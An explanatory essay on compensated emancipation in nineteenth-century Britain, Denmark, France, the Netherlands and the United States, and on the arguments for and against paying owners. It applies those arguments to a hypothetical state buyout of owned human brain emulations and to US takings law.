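# Compensated emancipation and buying out the owners of emulated workers

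## Paying owners to free workers, and what an owned emulation would be

Compensated emancipation means freeing enslaved people by law and paying their owners for the loss. It was a common way to end slavery in the nineteenth century. Britain did it in 1833, paying owners twenty million pounds, and France, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands also paid. In the United States most such proposals failed, and Southern slaveholders received nothing after they lost the Civil War. Beauvois, in *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*, counts about thirty national emancipations in the Americas between 1777 and 1888 that together freed more than 7.5 million people.

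An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has built one yet. If engineers succeed, and the law lets people or companies own emulations, the question of paying owners will return when a government wants to free these workers. One option is a buyout, in which the state buys every owner's claim to a class of workers in order to end those claims.

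### Three questions about payment

People arguing over compensation often conflate three questions: whether the owners have a right to payment, whether they will accept the reform without it, and who should pay. Answering one does not settle the others. A parliament may pay slaveholders who it thinks deserve nothing, because they have the votes to block abolition. It may also decide that slaveholders deserve the full price but make the newly freed people pay it.

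Around 1850, two years after Denmark freed their slaves, the former slaveholders of St Thomas and St John in the Danish West Indies petitioned the parliament in Copenhagen for compensation, which they claimed as a right. The extract in his2rie.dk's *Petition til den danske stat om erstatning for tabt arbejdskraft* lists what the government had done to encourage them. It had lent colonists money at reduced interest to buy people, had bought and sold slaves itself, and had taxed the owners every year for each slave. If owning slaves was a fault, the petitioners wrote, it "must be laid to the charge of the government".

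French politicians compensated slave owners without conceding that people could be property. Blériot (2000), in *La loi d'indemnisation des colons du 30 avril 1849*, describes a commission of March 1848 that refused to treat owning a person as a form of property. The commission held that if France owed anything, it owed the people who had suffered under slavery as much as those who had profited. The finance minister, Passy, later told the National Assembly that it was not a minister's business to ask by what right the owners got their money. He supported payment because the colonies had run out of credit and the money would restore it.

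In the Netherlands, the issue was getting owners to consent. Lauret (2024), in *No Emancipation without Compensation*, studied sixteen petitions that Amsterdam owners and investors, a loose group of 112 people and firms, sent to the king, ministers and parliament between 1833 and 1862. The petitioners at first defended slavery, but by 1852 they asked only that abolition wait until the terms suited them. Lauret concludes that they got their delay. The state of the treasury also helped them, because ministers who faced the cost in 1848 preferred to leave the matter alone.

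Owners can take payment in land or labour as well as cash, according to Beauvois. Britain's 1833 Act required freed people to work unpaid for their former owners for a term, called an apprenticeship. Gradual emancipation relies more heavily on labour as compensation. It frees people after a further term of service, or frees only those born after a set date. Under the laws of the northern American states, children born to enslaved mothers had to serve until an age between 18 and 28. This work compensated the owners, who received nothing from the treasury.

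### How Denmark, France and the Netherlands paid

| Country | Dates | People freed | Payment per person | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Freedom 3 July 1848, payment law 23 July 1853 | Roughly 20,000 | 50 dollars | Danish state |
| France | Decree 27 April 1848, payment law 30 April 1849 | About 248,000 | About 508 francs on average, 711.59 in Réunion | French state: 6 million francs in cash, 120 million through the public debt |
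| Netherlands | Law 1862, freedom 1 July 1863 | About 32,900 in Suriname, plus those on the islands | 300 guilders in Suriname, 200 on five islands, 100 on Saint Martin | Dutch state, largely from its East Indies surplus |

Beauvois gives 26,900 enslaved people for the Danish colonies, but that number dates from 1835. The Danish state paid a little over 5 million francs, or about a million dollars, which at 50 dollars per person covers roughly 20,000 people. Lauret reports a total of 9,864,360 guilders for the Netherlands. At 300 guilders per person, that covers about 32,900 people, so the total is probably for Suriname alone.

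Denmark compensated slave owners only after the people they had enslaved were free. According to the National Museum of Denmark's *The Abolition of Slavery in 1848*, the state had decided in 1847 to phase out slavery over twelve years, beginning with newborn babies. The enslaved population revolted in July 1848, and the governor-general declared slavery over. Hatchett's 1859 survey, *Statistics regarding landed properties in the Island of St. Croix*, records that the law awarding owners 50 dollars for every slave, whatever the age or sex, came five years later. The people were already free by then, so the money cannot have bought the owners' consent. Owners did expect it, though, and those who sold their estates during those five years kept the compensation claim for themselves. When a court transferred the estate Bonne Esperance in 1854, it valued the property at 25,000 dollars and the compensation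 at 3,300, which is payment for 66 people. CPH Post's *Caribbean colonies still weighing on the country's conscience a century later* (2017) gives the government's reason for paying as the financial hardship that abolition had caused the owners.

Denmark and the Netherlands used a per-head payment, a set price for each worker freed. France used a fixed pot, a capped total that the state divides among the claimants. The law of 1849 gave the owners 6 million francs in cash and a yearly income of 6 million at 5 percent, with a face value of 120 million. Blériot describes that income as twenty yearly instalments. If so, it was worth only about 75 million when the law passed, discounted at the same 5 percent, and the average in the table is somewhat high. In Réunion the payment came to a little over 40 percent of a slave's market value. Many small owners received less because they sold their certificates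 to speculators while waiting for the Assembly to act, some for as little as 150 francs. Portail Esclavage Réunion's *Compensation paid out to slave owners recorded in a database* puts the total cost at 1.3 percent of French national income and reports that over 30 percent of the recipients were people of colour who owned a few slaves.

The Dutch owners asked for more than the market price for each person, and parliament went through six bills between 1857 and 1862 before it settled on the flat rates. On Saint Martin the government had wanted to pay only 30 guilders a person, because the slaves there had already walked away and owners who cannot keep workers from leaving have little to sell.

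The Dutch money came from forced labour elsewhere in the empire. In the East Indies the colonial government ran the Cultivation System, which *Dutch Politics and Slavery in the Nineteenth Century* describes as forced labour by villagers. *Hoe de Javanen gedwongen werkten voor de afschaffing van de Surinaamse slavernij*, in the Dutch weekly Wynia's Week, traces the funds for abolition to the surplus from that labour. Another article in the weekly, *In Afrika en Azië bleef de slavernij gewoon bestaan*, estimates that one year's surplus could have bought out the West Indian slaves twice over. The freed people of Suriname also bore some of the burden. The Rijksmuseum's *Bill of exchange 'Abolition of Slavery'* notes that everyone there between 15 and 60 had to go on working for another ten years, for pay.

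### What an emulation is

In *The Age of Em*, a book about what a world of emulations would look like, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an emulation as a device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one particular human brain, and so has the same mental habits as that person. Engineers would scan the brain, reproduce its connections in a computer and run the model, without needing to understand how the brain produces thought.

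An emulation differs most from a human worker in being easy to copy. The template is the stored emulation from which working copies start, and a copy is one running emulation made from it. A new copy has every memory and habit of its template, then grows apart from the other copies as it has its own experiences. An owner could train one emulation for a job and then run a million copies of it. Each copy needs upkeep, the cost of keeping a worker working, which covers food and shelter for a person, or hardware and power for an emulation. In Hanson's scenario, most copies finish a short task and then end.

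A state that bought and freed a million copies of an emulated worker but left the template with its owner would achieve very little, since the owner could start a million more. It would have to take the template too, or outlaw owning new copies.

Human emulations are still a long way off. Emulating a brain requires recording its activity, reconstructing its wiring and modelling it digitally, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the post announcing a survey of the field. In the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. According to the key findings of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has recorded any animal's entire brain at the level of single neurons, but faithful emulation is plausible within the decade for animals with under a million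 neurons, such as fruit flies and bees. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

The most advanced results so far concern fruit flies. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain making a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model has 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million connections. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The simulated fly cannot form memories because experience does not change any of the connections. An emulated worker with this limitation could not be trained for a job.

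A map of the whole central nervous system of a male fly came out in September 2026. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) credits it to the research centre HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), and hobbyists soon had it playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded, "We have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations whose code was available lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

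### What owning one would mean

Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* (2016) treats ownership of a worker as a bundle of three rights, over the worker's pain, actions and income. Owners have packaged these rights in four ways. Under full control, the owner directs nearly everything the worker does and enforces orders with pain, as on a galley or in a cotton field. Under mixed control, the owner leaves many decisions to the worker, rarely uses pain and lets the worker keep some of the earnings. This was more often the arrangement for domestic slaves and those in complex jobs, some of whom bought their freedom. Under the debt arrangement, the worker chooses a job and a home but owes the owner a fixed sum, a share of income or both. This was common for slaves in Southern cities. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker and the worker's associates, and the worker often ends up owing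 money to whoever helped.

A buyout is a ransom that the state pays for a whole class of workers. What an owner gives up depends on the arrangement. An owner with full control loses command of the worker's entire day, while a creditor loses a stream of repayments. In every case the owner wants the surplus, which is what a worker produces in a year minus upkeep. An owned worker's market value, the price at which the worker would sell, reflects the surplus buyers expect in future.

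### Whether anyone would own them

Compensated emancipation requires owners to compensate, and economists disagree about how many there would be. Bryan Caplan, replying to Hanson in July 2016, expected a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves". Caplan argued that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and that humans could choose to copy only docile brains. Ordinary workers have some protection because their bosses do not know how much they could really do. An employer of emulations could find out by running a few dozen copies and making their lives depend on their performance, then hold every later copy to the same standard under threat of pain. Caplan saw little reason for human control to loosen later, since kindness would cost more as the economy grew and docile workers would not organise a revolt. Caplan also thinks that emulations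 would not be conscious. If so, there would be nobody to free, and a buyout would waste money.

Hanson gives several reasons to doubt that slavery would be common in an emulation economy. Most jobs would be complex, and threats work poorly when a job depends on the worker's judgement and goodwill. Debt would serve an owner about as well as slavery. Wages would be close to the cost of upkeep, so owning workers would bring little profit. The first people scanned would be successful volunteers from a world that forbids slavery, and they would not expect to become slaves.

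Some of Hanson's history is shaky. Hanson writes that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 percent in the Roman Empire and the American South. But the South held nearly 4 million slaves in 1860, and if they had been 10 percent of its population, the South would have had more people than the whole United States. In the British and French colonies, by Beauvois's figures, roughly four in five people were slaves. This is compatible with Hanson's view that the type of work determines how common slavery is, since full control of workers suited plantations. But it also means that slavery can take over most of a labour force when the law allows it and the work suits it.

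Much then depends on how closely an owner could watch. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that emulations may run far faster than people. A human owner who checked on them once a day would see them about once every three or four of their years, like the owner of a ship on a long voyage. An employer would learn much more from Caplan's trial runs about uniform tasks than about work that keeps changing. Owners could have other emulations keep watch, but those would need upkeep too.

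Even Hanson allows that the slave sector could be large if the law permits slavery and someone owns a single productive emulation, since copies of it could fill every job in which full control is profitable. A government might then face millions of owned workers but only a handful of owners.

There are three main positions on whether a state that frees owned workers should pay their owners. The first is that it should, because the owners bought the workers under its laws or because they will otherwise block the reform. The second is that the owners should get nothing, since nobody can rightfully own a person and any debt is owed to the workers. The third is that the state should pay the owners at the start and then recover the cost from the freed workers, through their labour or later earnings.

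## The case for paying the owners

Most people who argued for paying slaveholders in the British debates of 1833, or at an American convention in 1857, wanted slavery to end. Several denied that one person could own another. They gave four reasons for payment. The state had invited people to invest in slaves, so it should share the loss (reliance). Owners who got nothing might fight (peace). Taking one kind of property without payment would frighten the owners of every other kind (security). Enslaved people could not wait for better terms (urgency). These reasons support very different sums, and not all of them depend on the owners deserving anything.

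### Reliance

Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, put the British government's plan to the House of Commons on 14 May 1833. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he asked whether the planter alone should bear "the whole burthen of repairing the injustice". He said Parliament had concurred in that injustice for ages. He declined to discuss whether anyone could justly own another person.

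On 4 June, Lord St Vincent presented a petition from merchants and planters to the House of Lords and cited two earlier Acts. The first, from William III's reign, had taxed almost everything in the African trade except slaves. The second, passed under George III, encouraged foreigners as well as Britons to invest in colonial securities, which it specified as "lands and slaves", and people lent on mortgage because of it. The Earl of Ripon, a cabinet minister, replied that human nature recoiled from such property, but that the state had been a party to it. Hansard records him as saying that "a national wrong required a national remedy".

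The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* that property in human beings has no place in a society that even pretends to be just. But he thought that once a state has "expressly legalized it", and people have bought, sold and inherited slaves for generations, abolishing it without full compensation is "another wrong". He held that owners dispossessed of any property the state recognises should receive its value in money, or a yearly income equal to what it brought them. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) takes this as Mill's general view of reform, in which leaving even an immoral status quo requires giving something in exchange.

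Americans used the argument to call for dividing the cost between regions. Gerrit Smith, an abolitionist and former congressman from New York, said in his *Speech of Gerrit Smith at the National Compensation Convention* that "on the score of simple honesty" the North should share the South's losses. In the printed pamphlet, *Compensated emancipation*, he blames Northern commerce for openly upholding slavery. According to Genealogy Express, Samuel Rhoads had earlier asked Congress to compensate any state that freed its slaves. He conceded no right to the masters, but accepted that a nation that had shared the guilt might share the loss.

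By the 1830s many people in Britain had money in slavery without running a plantation. Draper shows in *The Price of Emancipation* that families had turned slave ownership into annuities, legacies, mortgages and marriage settlements, as they did with other property. Sir William Young's grandson claimed compensation on the family's West Indian estates, but it went to mortgagees and others with prior claims. Those lenders had relied on the law at least as much as the planter had.

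By 1833 it was doubtful how far they could still rely on it, and some of the best evidence is in Stanley's own speech. Parliament had resolved in 1823 to work towards ending slavery. Every colony with its own assembly rejected the reforms that followed in 1824, and none adopted any of the eight bills that London sent out in 1826. Anyone who bought slaves after 1823 had fair warning. Prices had also collapsed, partly because the sugar trade was in trouble. Stanley described an estate producing £1,400 a year that had once sold for £10,000 and had sold the year before for about one year's produce. Paying the latest buyer the old value would have given him a windfall.

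In the Commons debate of 11 June, reported in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, a speaker who was probably George Pryme of Cambridge argued that the laws recognised property in the slaves whom planters had imported, but never in those slaves' children. Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807, so if he was right, owners had a lawful claim to almost nobody under 25.

Even a sound reliance argument may not justify full compensation. Ripon wanted the state to bear its share of the cost, while Mill wanted the owners to get everything back, and shared fault supports only Ripon's position. If Parliament and the planters wronged the enslaved together, both also owe the enslaved before they owe each other, much as the French commission of 1848 held.

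Some contemporaries accepted this and still wanted to give the owners something. Lord Suffield called the slaves "stolen goods" but agreed that those who had countenanced the wrong should "partake of the penalty". The *Monthly Repository*, a London magazine, argued in July 1833 that owners had no legal or moral claim to compensation. In the passage reproduced by NCSE, an archive of nineteenth-century periodicals, the writer still thought they deserved consideration, because the law had led them to believe the goods "were honestly come by". That is a case for relieving hardship, which would help a widow living on an annuity but give a rich merchant very little.

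### Peace

The Duke of Wellington presented a petition from 1,960 bankers, merchants and planters on the same day as St Vincent's. He warned that if Parliament moved too fast, ignored the colonial assemblies and failed to compensate the owners, there could be scenes like those in the French colonies, presumably meaning the revolution in Haiti. One MP read the Commons a Jamaican newspaper's declaration that colonists were bound to resist any law forced on them.

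Stanley defended payment as a way to secure the colonists' co-operation. By 11 June the government had raised its offer from a £15 million loan to a £20 million grant, and he gave their co-operation as a reason. In the debate that day, Jervis, who opposed the grant, told the House that ministers might as well spend the millions on winning over MPs. Stanley then asked his critics whether they had never heard of buying the goodwill of premises. He said £2 million, £3 million or even £5 million would be well spent if it secured the colonists' help, which might "prevent an effusion of blood".

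Jervis had a point, because the amount needed to buy peace depends on how much trouble the owners can cause rather than on how much they lose. It may be far less than the value of the slaves. Another Jamaican paper, quoted in the same debate, expected the British government to pay only a third of that value (6s. 8d. in the pound) and said the colonists would take it. But owners with an army might demand more than their slaves are worth.

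In the United States, it was especially pacifists who made this argument. In 1856 Elihu Burritt, a Connecticut blacksmith and peace campaigner, published a plan for the "peaceful extinction of slavery", funded by public land sales. He wanted support from every party, and in a letter of 1 July 1857, *Elihu Burritt to T.J. Seward regarding a national convention*, he asked for an influential name from each of the other two parties. The convention met in Cleveland that August. John Rankin, an Ohio minister and abolitionist, told it that "Life was more precious than money, and… freedom was more precious than money" (quoted by Noyalas in *Book Review*). A hostile letter to the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, which the archive House Divided reproduces, gives the terms as $250 to the owner and $25 to the freed person.

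Paying owners can secure peace only if they are willing to sell, and Southern newspapers ridiculed the idea. The *National Era*, an antislavery paper in Washington, reprinted one attack in *The Emancipation Scheme* (1857), which asked whether half price was fair and honourable compensation and whether Connecticut clockmakers did business that way. The *Era* welcomed the convention but thought that the South, with the possible exceptions of Missouri and Delaware, had no wish to be rid of slavery.

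Payment might also protect freed people afterwards, since most of them go on living among their former owners. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the British owners did not deserve their £20 million but that paying them removed a motive for revenge, whereas defeated Southerners took revenge through the Black Codes and the Ku Klux Klan. The comparison is weaker than the article suggests, because freed people were a large majority in Jamaica and a minority in most of the South, and London could overrule a colonial assembly more easily than Washington could govern eleven hostile states. Payment did not bring lasting peace either. In 1865 Governor Eyre's troops killed hundreds of black Jamaicans while putting down the Morant Bay rising.

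### Security of property

St Vincent also told the Lords that all property rests on common law and statute, and that if Parliament let an "abstract right" override the law in one case, "the whole fabric of society would be split to pieces". Charles Buller, who thought the government was overpaying, told the Commons that property in slaves might be objectionable in the abstract, but that Parliament had to respect it because British law had established it.

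The legal scholar Frank Michelman gave this worry a more exact form in a 1967 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, "Property, Utility, and Fairness". Michelman was writing about public works and land regulation, not slavery. He asked when a government that harms some owners for the general good should pay them, and compared three quantities:

- The efficiency gain is what the measure is worth to those it benefits, minus what it costs those it harms.
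- Demoralization costs are the harm of refusing to pay. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers at going without compensation. They also include the production a society loses when these people, and others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less or turn to unrest.
- Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources it takes to value the losses and settle the claims.

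A government that goes ahead with a measure bears the settlement costs if it pays the owners and the demoralization costs if it doesn't. It should drop the measure if both exceed the gain. Otherwise, it should pay the owners if the settlement costs are smaller.

Settlement costs include the resources used to administer compensation, but not the compensation itself, which only moves money from taxpayers to owners. Britain's Slave Compensation Commission worked from 1834 to 1845 and, by Draper's count, had made more than 40,000 awards by 1838. Any reasonable estimate of the gain from ending slavery is enormous, so Michelman's rule would never have justified keeping it and bears only on whether to pay the owners.

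The effect of refusing compensation depends on what other owners would have concluded from it. If a factory owner sees abolition as the end of a unique evil, it gives him no reason to fear for his factory. But Mill's chapter puts slaves first in a list of things that should never have been property, followed by army commissions, the right to appoint clergy, and monopolies. Holders of these other privileges might well have thought they would lose them next. Mill also called it "absurd", however, to claim compensation for a change in tariffs, which everyone knows can vary from year to year. Owners can apparently tell a settled institution from a temporary favour, and a government can reduce their alarm by saying clearly which one it is abolishing.

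American history is some evidence that emancipation without compensation would have caused little alarm among other property owners. The United States freed nearly four million people without paying Southern owners, and investment in railways and factories boomed afterwards. But other owners may have seen the loss as a penalty for rebellion, a reason that would not have applied to loyal planters in Jamaica.

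Paying the owners also has demoralizing effects. The freed people see the state reward those who held them, and investors learn that the state will cover their losses if they put money into something that ought to be illegal. A full accounting under Michelman's rule would have to subtract both effects from the benefits of paying.

### Urgency

Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the antislavery side in the Commons, had no sympathy for the planters' claims, but he told the House that he "cheerfully voted for the compensation" because it would greatly benefit the slaves. He then moved to hold back half of the money until the apprenticeships had ended and the freed people had full civil rights, so that owners would gain by ending the apprenticeships early. The Commons rejected this by 277 votes to 142.

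The case for paying is hard to rebut when one person's freedom is at stake. Anthony Burns escaped from Virginia to Boston, and in 1854 a federal commissioner sent him back under the Fugitive Slave Act. Famous Trials' *The Ransom of Anthony Burns* recounts how a minister in Massachusetts learned where Burns was and wrote to his new owner, who offered to sell him for $1,300. Leonard Grimes, a Baptist minister in Boston, raised the money, and Burns was free in early 1855. If the donors had refused on principle to pay a slaveholder, Burns would have remained a slave, probably for another ten years.

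But the seller could use the $1,300 to buy somebody else. While slavery remains legal, buying one person's freedom may only change who is enslaved, and if enough rescuers do it, they raise the price of slaves and the reward for holding them. A national buyout avoids this by closing the market.

Willingness to pay can also slow emancipation down. The Amsterdam petitioners spent the years up to 1862 asking for better terms, while people in Suriname remained enslaved. Slaves in the Danish West Indies freed themselves by revolt five years before any compensation law. The Cato article favours payment over war but acknowledges that American slavery might have lasted a couple of decades longer without the Civil War. Nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860, so another twenty years would have meant about 80 million person-years of slavery. Urgency is therefore a reason to choose the fastest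 method, and negotiating payment is fastest only if the owners are close to agreeing and the state sets a deadline.

### If the owners have no moral claim

Suppose that nobody can acquire any right to own a person, whatever the law says and however much they paid. The arguments from peace and urgency still hold, because a ransom can be worth paying to a kidnapper. The argument from security mostly holds too, since it concerns the fears of other owners, although it weakens as the public comes to see slaveholding as theft. The argument from reliance no longer justifies full compensation. It supports only the *Monthly Repository*'s case for helping people whom the law misled, and the enslaved have a stronger claim on the same money.

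The arguments also support different amounts of compensation. The reliance argument supports refunding what an owner reasonably invested, and the security argument supports paying enough to reassure other investors. The arguments from peace and urgency support paying only the least that owners will accept, and nothing to an owner who cannot resist or delay. A government that pays full market value is therefore paying more than it needs to, unless it accepts Mill's argument.

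### What carries over to emulations

Nobody yet owns a human emulation, so nobody has relied on a law that allows it. Mill's conditions for compensation were that the law had expressly allowed the ownership and that people had traded and inherited the property for generations. The first investors in emulated workers would meet neither condition, and they would be buying long after most countries had abolished slavery. But their claim would strengthen with time. If pension funds held shares in emulation companies and banks lent against templates, the losses from emancipation would spread through the economy, as Draper describes in Britain.

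Pryme's distinction between imported slaves and their children matters much more for emulations. A company might spend heavily on scanning a brain and training the template, then make a million copies for little more than the price of the hardware. Reliance could justify refunding the scan and the training, but not paying the market value of every copy, especially those made after a government has announced that it intends to free emulations.

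In the United States, an owner would probably also sue under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. AI companies have begun to use this clause. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in December 2025 against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. The company's appeal was still pending in June.

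The case concerns disclosure, and a court could decide it without addressing the ownership of workers, but the doctrine behind it is more relevant. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Takings Clause. Trade secrecy is also the main legal protection for a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a company would probably claim the same protection for a template. A court first asks whether the regulation has destroyed all economically beneficial use of the property. If it has, the regulation is a taking. If not, the court weighs how much value the owner lost, whether the law upset reasonable investment-backed expectations, and whether the measure resembles a classic seizure. A law that freed every copy and banned the sale of templates might well destroy all of the templates' value to the owner.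 But judges disagree about whether the total-loss rule applies to anything except land. When a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients, one judge in the majority applied the rule and the other refused.

In *Monsanto*, the Court held that the government's use of the company's data could be a taking only if the company had submitted the data while the statute promised secrecy. Under the same expectations test, a legislature could take the simple precaution of licensing emulation companies from the start on the condition that it may later free the workers without payment. This would put ownership in the same class as Mill's tariffs. Some scholars would object that the state cannot make a company give up its property rights in return for a licence. Musser also recommends letting companies claim compensation through arbitration, since a court would then be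 less likely to strike down the whole law.

Several states have legislated that AI is not a person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI in 2024. An owner would cite these laws as evidence that investors could reasonably expect to keep what they bought. The laws would also help an owner rebut the claim that emulations had been persons all along. If they had been, the Thirteenth Amendment would have made owning them illegal from the start, and the Fourteenth forbids paying for the emancipation of slaves.

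The three laws would strengthen an owner's claim somewhat, but much less than the British Acts that named slaves as security for loans. They withhold personhood without granting anyone title, and a later legislature can repeal them. They were also written before any human emulation existed, and a court might decide that a working copy of a particular person's brain is not "artificial intelligence". All three also deny personhood to animals, yet when states restrict what owners may do to animals, they do not compensate the owners.

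Owners of emulations would be unlikely to raise an army, but they could resist emancipation by hiding templates or moving them to a country that still allowed ownership. A government might pay them to hand over every template, and the price would depend on how well the government could search for the templates itself.

Freeing emulations could be far more urgent than freeing human slaves was. If emulations ran fast enough to experience three or four years between an owner's daily checks, as McCluskey imagined, a year of parliamentary debate would last more than a thousand years for them. In Hanson's scenario, most copies end after a short task, so nearly all of those working when the debate began would be gone before the vote.

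## The case for paying the owners nothing

### The argument from title

If nobody can have title to a person, meaning a rightful claim to own them, then a government that frees slaves takes nothing from their owners and has no loss to compensate. In that case, the only people with a claim to money are those who worked without wages.

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published an early version of this argument under a pseudonym in 1781. In *Reflections on Negro Slavery* he called slavery worse than theft, because a master takes the slave's time, strength and any chance of acquiring goods. He concluded that a law freeing slaves "does not attack property" but stops tolerating an act that the law should have punished with death. The sovereign owes the master nothing, he argued, just as it owes nothing to a thief whom a court orders to give up stolen goods. To owners who pointed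 out that the law had allowed slavery, he replied that tolerating a crime may make it impossible to punish but "cannot grant a real right to the profit from the crime".

American abolitionists took the same position in December 1833, a few months after Britain agreed to pay its slaveholders. Garrison and other reformers founded the American Anti-Slavery Society in Philadelphia, and its *Declaration of Sentiments* lists five reasons for giving planters nothing. Payment would surrender the principle that "man cannot hold property in man". Slavery is a crime, so it is not an article for sale. Freeing a slave restores property to its rightful owner, the slave. Emancipation would destroy only "nominal, not real property", since the workers would still be there and would work better as free labourers. And any compensation should go to "the outraged and guiltless slaves". The signers also did not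 think that time could improve the owners' claim, and held that if the slaves had been in bondage since the Pharaohs, their right to freedom would only have grown stronger.

The point about nominal property is right for the country as a whole but wrong for the planters. A slave's market value measured how much of the worker's product an owner could take, and was not extra wealth on top of the worker's skill and strength. Emancipation transferred that share of the product to the worker. The historian Amanda Kleintop (2025), in *Counting the Cost of Freedom*, puts the owners' loss at nearly half of the white South's wealth. The signers had also promised planters that their workers would be "doubly valuable" once free, but after the Civil War many freed people refused to work in gangs or for the old hours, and the planters complained bitterly.

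Ralph Waldo Emerson put the slaves' claim to compensation into verse in *Boston Hymn*, which he read at the Music Hall in Boston on 1 January 1863, the day Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation. God, who speaks in the poem, orders the listeners to pay a ransom to the owner and fill the bag to the brim, then asks who the owner is and answers, "The slave is owner, / And ever was. Pay him." In an earlier verse, anyone who turns another person's labour into money goes "in pawn to his victim". On this view the slaveholder is in debt to the slave, so a government that pays neither of them is right to refuse the slaveholder but still leaves the slave without the compensation he is owed.

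### The buyer who paid in good faith

Most slaveholders in 1833 or 1860 had bought or inherited people under laws that allowed it, rather than kidnapping them, which is why the reliance argument appealed even to some abolitionists. The American economist Henry George attacked that argument in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), which argued for making land common property. He thought private ownership of land was as great a wrong as slavery. In a chapter called *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation*, he pointed out that the common law gives nothing to an innocent buyer whose land turns out to belong to someone else. The buyer can lose the house he built on the land, and he may have to account for the profits he made there. George wrote that landowners had built up this rule for their own disputes, so they could hardly complain about it. He did not want to go that far himself, and would have let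 them keep their buildings and other improvements.

George also argued that the wrong was ongoing. A horse thief's crime is over once he has the horse, but a landlord takes part of what people produce every day, and so does a slaveholder. George saw no reason for people to put up with this just because it had been done to them before.

The comparison with land law leaves out the seller. A buyer who has to give up a stolen horse can usually sue whoever sold it to him. The state sometimes sold slaves itself, as the Danish petitioners pointed out, and its courts had enforced every private sale. So the argument from title shows that the enslaved owe the owners nothing, but it does not quite show that the state owes the owners nothing. Even then, a seller of stolen goods only has to refund the price. A buyer who knew about the theft has a weak case, and everyone who bought a slave knew he was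 buying a person.

George had a separate objection to paying market value. Suppose a piece of land brings in £30 a year but sells for £1,000, because buyers expect rents to rise. If the state borrows £1,000 at 5 percent to buy it, taxpayers owe £50 a year in interest for land that yields £30. The landlord now draws more from taxes than he did from rent. George wrote in *Land and People* that Scotland's landlords "would still have a lien upon Scottish labour".

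Part of this argument applies to slavery, because freed people who pay taxes to cover the interest on compensation bonds are still working partly for their old owners. But a land buyout moves only money, so the public gains nothing if the price equals the value of all the future rent, whereas a buyout of slaves ends the owner's power to whip them and sell their children, even if he loses no income.

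St Vincent had warned the Lords that ignoring property in slaves would endanger every other kind. Only fourteen years after American emancipation, George cited it as a precedent for taking land without payment, which seems to support the warning. But no American state nationalised its land, so most voters apparently saw a difference between owning land and owning people.

### What a promise of payment encourages

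The economic case against compensation comes mainly from Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard. In *Legal Transitions*, Adler credits Kaplow's 1986 article *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* with overturning the conventional wisdom on whether governments should compensate people who lose when the law changes. Kaplow restated the argument in *Transition Policy* (2003), using floods, dangerous products and highways as examples.

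If a government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years and pass the losses to taxpayers in wet ones. Kaplow argues that compensating firms for changes in the law has the same effect. A firm that expects compensation if the state bans its product has no reason to worry that the product may turn out to be harmful, so it invests too much in making it. Without that promise, the firm weighs the risk. Large companies can bear it because their shareholders have many other investments, and smaller investors can often insure against it.

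The same reasoning applies to a slave market. Let V be what a slave is worth to a buyer if slavery lasts, p the chance that the state abolishes it right after the sale, and c the share of V that the state would then pay. A buyer who is indifferent to risk will pay up to V × [1 − p(1 − c)]. If V is $1,000 and p is 40 percent, that comes to $600 with no compensation, $800 with half and $1,000 with full. With full compensation, the buyer will therefore bid as if slavery were permanent. Higher prices give traders more reason to import people and lenders more reason to accept them as security.

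The more easily owners can add workers, the more harm this does. Once Britain and the United States had banned the slave trade, the enslaved population could grow lawfully only through births. An owner of emulations could start new copies in an afternoon. If a government announced a per-head payment higher than the cost of starting a copy, owners would soon start many more copies for the government to pay for.

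Kaplow considers arguments from reliance circular. Whether people can reasonably expect compensation depends on whether governments pay it, so a government cannot use those expectations to decide which rule to adopt. This is a problem for anyone who argues that owners should be paid because they expected to keep their slaves. It is less of a problem for Mill, who also thought that the state had taken on an obligation by expressly legalising the property.

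Kaplow also answers the worry about other people's property. Investors save and produce less if they fear that a government may seize capital of any kind, but if they fear that it may seize dangerous assets or assets used to commit crimes, they avoid acquiring those assets, which is what the government wants. By this reasoning, refusing to pay would have had the benefit of alarming people who were thinking of buying slaves.

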